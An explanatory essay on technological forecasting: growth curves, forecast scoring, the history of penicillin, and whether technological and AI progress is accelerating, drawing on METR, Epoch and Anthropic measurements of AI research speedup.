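# Accelerating Technological Change and Forecasting the Order in Which Capabilities Arrive

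## What does it mean to forecast the pace, the date and the order of capabilities?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, drugs, materials and software will be able to do, and when. Forecasters extend past trends, question experts, build models or combine the three. They predict capabilities, meaning things a technology can do at a stated level of performance, cost and reliability. A capability is a milestone if it is defined precisely enough for people to agree on whether and when someone reached it. For example, "a solar plant that sells electricity for under two cents a kilowatt-hour without subsidy" is a milestone, but "cheap solar power" is too vague to be one.

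A forecaster can try to work out how fast a technology is improving (its pace), when it will reach a given milestone (the date), and which of two milestones will come first (the order).

Artificial intelligence offers an example of each. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports METR's finding that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a statement about pace. METR's prediction that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years is a date forecast. An example of an order forecast would be that this will happen before driverless trucks run on ordinary roads in all weather.

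A forecast date can be calculated from the pace of progress, but a small error in the pace can move the date a lot. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 4 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is 2,400 times as long, or a little over 11 doublings. Those doublings take 79 months at seven months each and 56 months at five months each, so a two-month error in the doubling time moves the date by almost two years. Even with an error of that size, a forecast of the order of two milestones can still be right if the gap between them is wide or if the same error shifts both dates.

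### Stages, and the example of penicillin

Most technologies have several possible arrival dates, because a capability passes through stages: laboratory demonstration, usable product, wide use, and effect on society. Penicillin took more than sixteen years to get from laboratory demonstration to pharmacies, according to the dates in the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

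On September 3, 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mold on a dish in his London laboratory had cleared away the bacteria around it. His paper of June 1929 mentioned medical treatment only in passing. For a while the "mold juice" seemed mainly useful for sorting one kind of bacteria from another, and the chemists who tried to purify it failed. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem in earnest at Oxford in 1939, growing the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In 1940 they showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. On February 12, 1941, a policeman named Albert Alexander was the first patient to receive the Oxford drug. He improved within days, but then the supply ran out and he died.

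The remaining work was mostly manufacturing. British chemical firms were busy with the war, so Florey went to the United States that summer. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, and found a better strain on a moldy cantaloupe. Engineers then had to learn to grow the mold in deep tanks, which foamed and overheated. Pfizer opened the first large commercial deep-tank plant on March 1, 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. The last stage, a large fall in deaths from infection, has no single date.

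Two forecasts can give very different dates and both be right if they are about different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The report separates three stages: the capability exists, people deploy it, and society begins to change. A prediction of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with an economist's prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045. The gaps between stages vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

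Because the gaps between stages vary, the order at one stage can reverse at the next. Britain treated its first patient with Oxford's penicillin in February 1941, thirteen months before American producers had enough to treat one in New Haven. But because of differences in factory production, American pharmacies began selling penicillin to the public on March 15, 1945, and British pharmacies only on June 1, 1946.

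The drug example compared two countries, but the same arithmetic applies to two technologies. Suppose engineers demonstrate battery A in 2030 and battery B in 2033, and A needs ten years of factory development while B needs four. B goes on sale in 2037 and A in 2040. The order reverses whenever the first technology's extra development time exceeds its head start, so a forecast of order means little unless it specifies which stage, such as demonstration or sale, it refers to for both technologies.

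### Three growth curves

Most forecasts of pace assume one of three curves. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper on human population, obtains all three from one equation, dy/dt = a·y, where y is the growing quantity and a is its growth rate. The curve depends on how a changes as y grows.

If a stays constant, growth is exponential:

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/D)

In exponential growth, the doubling time D is constant. The standard example is Moore's law in its usual form, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a well-known advocate of extending such curves into the future.

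If a increases with y, growth is faster than exponential and the doubling time shrinks. The simplest case is the hyperbola:

y(t) = K/(T − t)

Here the doubling time is always half the time left until the date T. With a century to go, y doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and at T it becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that the human population grows roughly this way because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping itself alive. They fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got a T late in 2026, which is why their full title includes the date Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026.

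The date was partly a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), but the curve predicted population well for a while. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who finds that it beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Growth then slowed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The hyperbola also fits a shorter period than its inventors thought. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that it fits from about 1700 to 2000 but not earlier. No physical quantity can follow such a curve all the way to T, so a hyperbolic trend can at best describe a limited period.

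If a falls toward zero as y approaches a ceiling L, growth is S-shaped. The most common version is the logistic curve:

dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y

While y is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is very close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L, and slows after that. The table compares an exponential that doubles every period with two logistic curves that have the same starting value and the same k.

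| Period | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

Through period 4 the columns stay within 2 percent of each other, a gap that modest measurement errors would hide. Someone at that point has seen four doublings and has almost no information about whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000 or far higher.

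More careful statistics cannot fix this. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data constrain the growth rate k well but the ceiling L very little. The paper also constructs S-curves that coincide exactly until they reach half the ceiling, so no one could tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect early measurements.

Curve-fitting software will still produce a ceiling, but it tends to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends favoring the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasts of "peak oil" are an example of this problem. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but Sandberg and colleagues found that production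 was still increasing when they wrote.

The same dispute has arisen over AI. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025 and placed the inflection point on June 6, 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so their fit left room for only one more doubling. They acknowledged that they used only 15 models, did not test the fit on later data, and could not rule out either curve from data alone. METR then estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Sarma and colleagues note was above the exponential trend. METR's chart still showed an exponential rise when it added Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. These results are evidence against a ceiling in 2025, but they provide little evidence about whether there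 is a higher one.

Ge and colleagues also proved that when overall capability is the product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points, it can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. In their account, training larger models on more data drove the early gains in AI, and training models to reason step by step took over as those gains slowed. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on new inventions continuing to arrive, which the past trend does not guarantee.

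### Probabilities and how to score them

Several curves often fit the same data, so a useful forecast includes a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a milestone is reached before 2035 or that capability A arrives before capability B. A single outcome can hardly show such a forecast to be wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but a long list of forecasts is easier to judge. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events she gave a 70 percent chance occur, and likewise for her other probabilities.

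Calibration alone is too easy a test of a forecaster. Suppose that in 12 of 20 pairs of inventions, the one listed first arrives first. Someone who knows only that overall rate can say "60 percent" for every pair and be perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster says 90 percent for ten of the pairs, and the invention listed first arrives first in nine of them. She says 30 percent for the other ten, and it arrives first in three. Her forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they are far more useful because they distinguish the likelier pairs from the less likely ones.

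The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

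Scores of this kind can't be collected until the events happen, which is a serious problem for forecasts that reach decades ahead. Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, has a strong calibration record on questions that have resolved. But Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to distant, unprecedented events.

A hindcast tests a forecasting method without waiting for the future to arrive. The tester gives the method only the data available up to some past date, then scores its forecast against what followed. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data already in hand. The population hyperbola of 1960 fit its data closely, with a typical error of about 7 percent across nearly two thousand years, but that was the easier test.

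Von Foerster and colleagues offered an apparent hindcast, but it shows only that their curve is consistent with itself. They calculated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They measured both errors against the doomsday date from their own fit. Birchenall's example, which Nautilus quotes, compares a forecast with actual population. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* puts the population in 1693 at only about 0.58 billion. Even a proper hindcast can make a method look better than it is, since whoever picks the method today already knows which trends lasted.

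### Why the order matters

In 1943 the War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry, took charge of expanding penicillin output. One of its main goals was to have enough of the drug before the invasion of Europe. Pfizer's deep-tank plant opened about three months before the D-Day landings of June 6, 1944. Florey judged in 1949 that without the American manufacturers there would not have been enough penicillin by D-Day to treat all the severe casualties. The drug would have done much the same good if it and the invasion had both come six months later, but if only the drug had been delayed, many of that summer's wounded would have gone without it.

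A protection is of little use if it arrives after the danger it was meant for, even if someone forecast its date accurately. Sarma and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely deployed, whereas a vaccine or software patch protects people only once it reaches them. The useful comparison is therefore usually between when the danger will first exist and when the protection will be in wide use. If a vaccine works in the laboratory a year before an outbreak but needs two more years to reach mass production, it will reach mass production a year after the outbreak begins.

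## Is technological change speeding up?

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) makes the best-known case that technological change is speeding up. Kurzweil argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so technology improves exponentially, and the exponential growth rate itself rises. In his account, progress from any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but by then engineers have found another method, so overall growth remains exponential. He counted five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit.

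Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That total fits a generous calculation that counts each decade at the speed reached by its end. The first ten years count as 20, the next ten as 40, and the whole century as 20,460. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. More importantly, nobody can measure a "year of progress", so Kurzweil relied on two substitutes, the amount of computing a dollar buys and the spacing of historical milestones.

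### A loop between knowledge and computing power

Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Put the first equation into the second and dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, which is ordinary exponential growth. The loop alone does not shorten the doubling time. To get that result, Kurzweil added N, the world's spending on computing, and let it grow exponentially:

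dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Knowledge now grows at the rate c₁c₂N, which rises every year. But the extra acceleration comes entirely from growth in the budget, and it ends when that growth stops.

Kurzweil's data seemed to show acceleration. Across 49 machines, he found that computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve he fitted implies a 25-million-fold improvement between 2001 and 2026. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, which compounds to about 25,000-fold over the same 25 years. Different measures of computing may explain part of that thousandfold gap, but the rate in the report stayed about the same for sixty years rather than accelerating.

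In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already shown how much depends on the first equation. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it, so V = e^W. If unaided humans add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and dW/dt = V, then dV/dt = V², whose solution is the hyperbola V = 1/(T − t). Kurzweil knew that innovations usually multiply computing power. He called his own additive version conservative and repeated it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

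Both men assumed that better computers help people build better computers. But they disagreed about how hard each improvement is compared with the last, so one calculated steady exponential growth and the other calculated growth that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

### The milestones and their critics

Kurzweil also drew evidence from history. The first steps of life took billions of years, the great changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted the time from each event of this kind to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero.

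The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early events were arbitrary choices. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, pointed out that a chart with these axes will show the singularity arriving "now" in whatever year someone draws it. Suppose, for example, that a historian remembers recent events in more detail than old ones, and lists milestones 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so history appears to be speeding up. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have seen the same pattern and concluded that the singularity was due in about 1500.

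Kurzweil replied with fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which showed much the same pattern. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't answer Kelly well, because modern compilers may all divide recent history more finely. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected lists of this kind for a study published in 2002, fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak. The lists don't establish whether change is speeding up, and economists have looked for quantities with better-defined units.

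### What economists have found

Over the very long run, growth did speed up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to world population. Everyone can use an invention once one person has made it, so a population twice as large should improve its technology about twice as fast. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. More people therefore produced more ideas, which supported still more people, so the population's growth rate rose with its size.

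Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, though, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

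The loop ended when more technology no longer produced more potential inventors. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and the growth rate of world population has fallen since the 1960s. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for roughly a century and a half, through electrification, antibiotics and the computer, without lasting acceleration.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested whether computers could restart the acceleration of growth. In his model, growth takes off if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough. As they get cheaper, businesses use so much more of them that their share of the economy rises, and their rapid improvement eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. Signs of this would appear long before any explosion, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share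 of income going to the owners of capital. Most of these signs were missing. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that any take-off on that trend was many decades away, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Nearly all his data predate the present generation of AI, so his tests are weaker evidence about the next ten years than about the first sixty years of computing.

### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

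A steady growth rate looks less reassuring given the research effort needed to maintain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated research productivity in several fields by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

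Computer chips are a striking example of falling research productivity. Transistor counts kept growing by about 35 percent a year, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had fallen by 6.8 percent a year. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

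Economists describe this with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = constant × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is positive, the same researchers achieve smaller and smaller percentage gains, so S has to grow to keep the growth rate constant.

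β can be estimated as the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For chips, this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 3.1, because research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology, as economists measure it, improved by only about 1.6 percent. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but it fell much less for each doubling of A.

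Now suppose that better technology also does research, so that S rises as A^k. A value of k = 1 means that doubling the level of technology doubles effective research effort. Substituting gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(k − β)

If k exceeds β, the exponent is positive and each advance makes the next one come faster. If k equals β, growth is exponential. If k is less than β, growth slows even though machines still contribute. The table shows the results for both estimates.

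| | Computer chips | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Research effort needed after A doubles, to keep the growth rate constant | 1.15 times as much | 8.6 times as much |
| Growth rate after A doubles, if k = 1 | 1.74 times as high | 0.23 times as high |

The same AI researchers would therefore make progress accelerate if AI research resembles chip research, but would not prevent a slowdown if it resembles the economy at large. For chips with k = 1, the formula makes A infinite after about three and a half years, which mainly shows that k could not stay at 1 for that long.

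Several of the earlier disagreements are about the values of these two exponents. Kurzweil's basic equations correspond to k = 1 and β = 1, so he needed growing budgets to get any acceleration. Moravec's equations and the simplest form of Kremer's theory both correspond to k = 1 and β = 0. In Kremer's theory, the fall in birth rates broke the link from A to S, so k dropped to zero or below.

Chip designers have used computers for decades, so Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity already includes whatever help computers gave them. The estimate of 0.2 is therefore what remains of β after subtracting that help, and AI would have to add at least another 0.2 on top of it. A feedback loop also need not lead to acceleration. Better chips helped engineers design better chips for half a century, and the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers.

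### How fast AI has improved

Today, people claim acceleration most often about AI, and two series track its pace. One is METR's time horizon at 50 percent success. The values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
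| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

In January, METR (2026) revised its original seven-month doubling time using more and longer tasks. The new estimates, released as Time Horizon 1.1, were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and its share of the budget cannot keep growing indefinitely.

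That slowdown had not appeared by November 20, 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The pace is about twice what it was before 2024 and has stayed roughly level since.

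These doubling times are less exact than they look. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and it has been running out of the second kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The low end of that interval implies a doubling every 4.8 months since o1, and the high end implies one every 2.1 months. A range that wide could hide a large acceleration or a slowdown. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them.

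The choice of tasks matters as much as their length. METR's suite consists mainly of self-contained problems with answers that a computer can check, which are also the problems on which companies can most easily use reinforcement learning. In November METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling time of 3.6 months applies to checkable tasks, and nobody has a comparable series for tasks that call for judgment.

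The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organization Epoch AI, draws on more sources, combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates a faster trend from early 2024, just when many people were saying that training larger models was no longer worthwhile. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 150 to 167 in thirteen months, or about 16 points a year.

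The two series agree well. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. The two measures are only partly independent, since both favor tasks that are easy to grade.

In both series, therefore, the rate increased once, around 2024, and was fairly constant afterward. An idea production function with k well above β would instead produce a rate that keeps rising. The steady pace has also depended on fast-growing inputs. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get about tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. If spending stopped rising, the factor would be 4.5, even if algorithms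 kept improving at the same rate without the extra money.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An acceleration driven by AI should be visible inside AI companies before it appears in public charts. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If coding takes a third of a project's time, automating all of it shortens the project by only a third.

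Anthropic was more cautious about speed itself. It has committed to extra security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) By late September it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

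METR then spent eleven weeks investigating from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's internal benchmark scores, computing use and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

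The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4, which makes the estimate look less firm. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

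Anthropic has doubled its pace while the best public ECI score has kept rising at the same rate as before. This may be partly because Anthropic was catching up, as Naam argues, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while. Another reason is that METR saw three internal models that the public has not. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but that conclusion relies heavily on three recent data points.

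METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. By contrast, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much came from AI.

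Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

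Gains in personal productivity seem to translate only weakly into faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in individual output went with only a twofold gain in the pace of improvement. They were probably too optimistic, and the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, probably limit the overall pace.

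### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace need not keep rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would go on accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition for AI software is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
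- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent rise in AI capabilities
- the percentage rise in capabilities from a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency

In the notation used above, the return to research is 1/β and the product of the other two is k, so their condition is again that k exceeds β. Even β alone is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between 3 and 10 times a year, while research staff and computing power grow between 2 and 3.3 times. Those ranges allow a β from about 0.3 to 1.1, which is above the estimate for chips and well below the one for the whole economy.

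In terms of the ECI, their condition for progress to sustain its own acceleration is that each one-point rise makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. So in September 2026 the loop was about three fifths as strong as this condition requires, and it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

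METR's later finding of a doubled pace makes the 9 percent figure look dated, since that figure came from a period when AI helped less. The finding does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because the condition assumes constant staff and computing power, and Anthropic's grew throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then fade, which they call a growth spurt. If training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that one infinitely efficient saves only half of the total. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples and leaves the higher ones for people. An early burst of AI discoveries may therefore be a poor guide to how fast later ones will come.

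One METR experiment is consistent with this. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a March 2026 entry that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small gains. Anthropic's strongest internal models might do better, but METR has not published such a test of them.

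Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmarks themselves are misleading. In September 2026 he argued that success on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat, and in November he compared newer records from OpenAI and Google with the public charts. On the companies' actual research work, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

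Some of that gap comes from the definitions. METR times people who are skilled but new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a factor of ten still leaves about a threefold gap at OpenAI and a fourfold gap at Google. A constant gap would also matter little for the pace, since a 33-fold difference is only five doublings. The slower growth is the more serious part of Naam's argument, but it was measured over a few months at one company, and employees may hand AI harder problems as they come to trust it more. Even so, these are the only published figures on the length of real research tasks that AI completes, and they show no acceleration.

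### Where each measure stands

| Measure | Earlier pace | Latest pace | Speeding up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Growth rate rising until the 1960s | Growth rate falling | No |
| US income per person | About 2% a year | About 2% a year | No |
| Computing per dollar | About 1.5 times a year | About 1.5 times a year | No |
| METR time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Once, around 2024 |
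| Best public ECI score | About 8 points a year | 14 to 16 points a year | Once, around 2024 |
| Anthropic's internal index | Rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times that rate | Probably, by an uncertain amount |
| Length of real research tasks at OpenAI | Few data | Growing more slowly than METR's trend | No sign yet |

Only Anthropic's index suggests an acceleration that is still under way, and the public ECI should soon test this. The best ECI score will reach about 182 in September 2027 if it keeps rising by 15 points a year, or near 195 if the whole frontier moves at 1.9 times that rate.

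## How far ahead can the pace of one technology be predicted?

Extending the ECI trend to September 2027 assumes that the past pace will hold for another year. AI's record is too short to show how well such assumptions hold over ten or twenty years, but many older technologies have decades of yearly cost data. Their costs have changed in very different ways. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress* that coal cost about the same when they wrote as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. The cost of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

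A forecaster extending a trend like solar's has to decide what will stay constant, and then find out how quickly the forecast becomes inaccurate.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = initial cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so it is negative when a technology gets cheaper. A μ of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

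Wright's law replaces the calendar with experience. In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, who studied the cost of building airplanes, found that costs fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

Wright's explanation was that workers became better at the job and got better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers have applied his rule to products whose designs keep changing, such as computer memory.

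If everyone stopped buying a product, its cost would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would stop falling under Wright's law. In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart, because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, each year adds the same fraction of a doubling, so Wright's law with ω = μ/r gives the same forecast as Moore's. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

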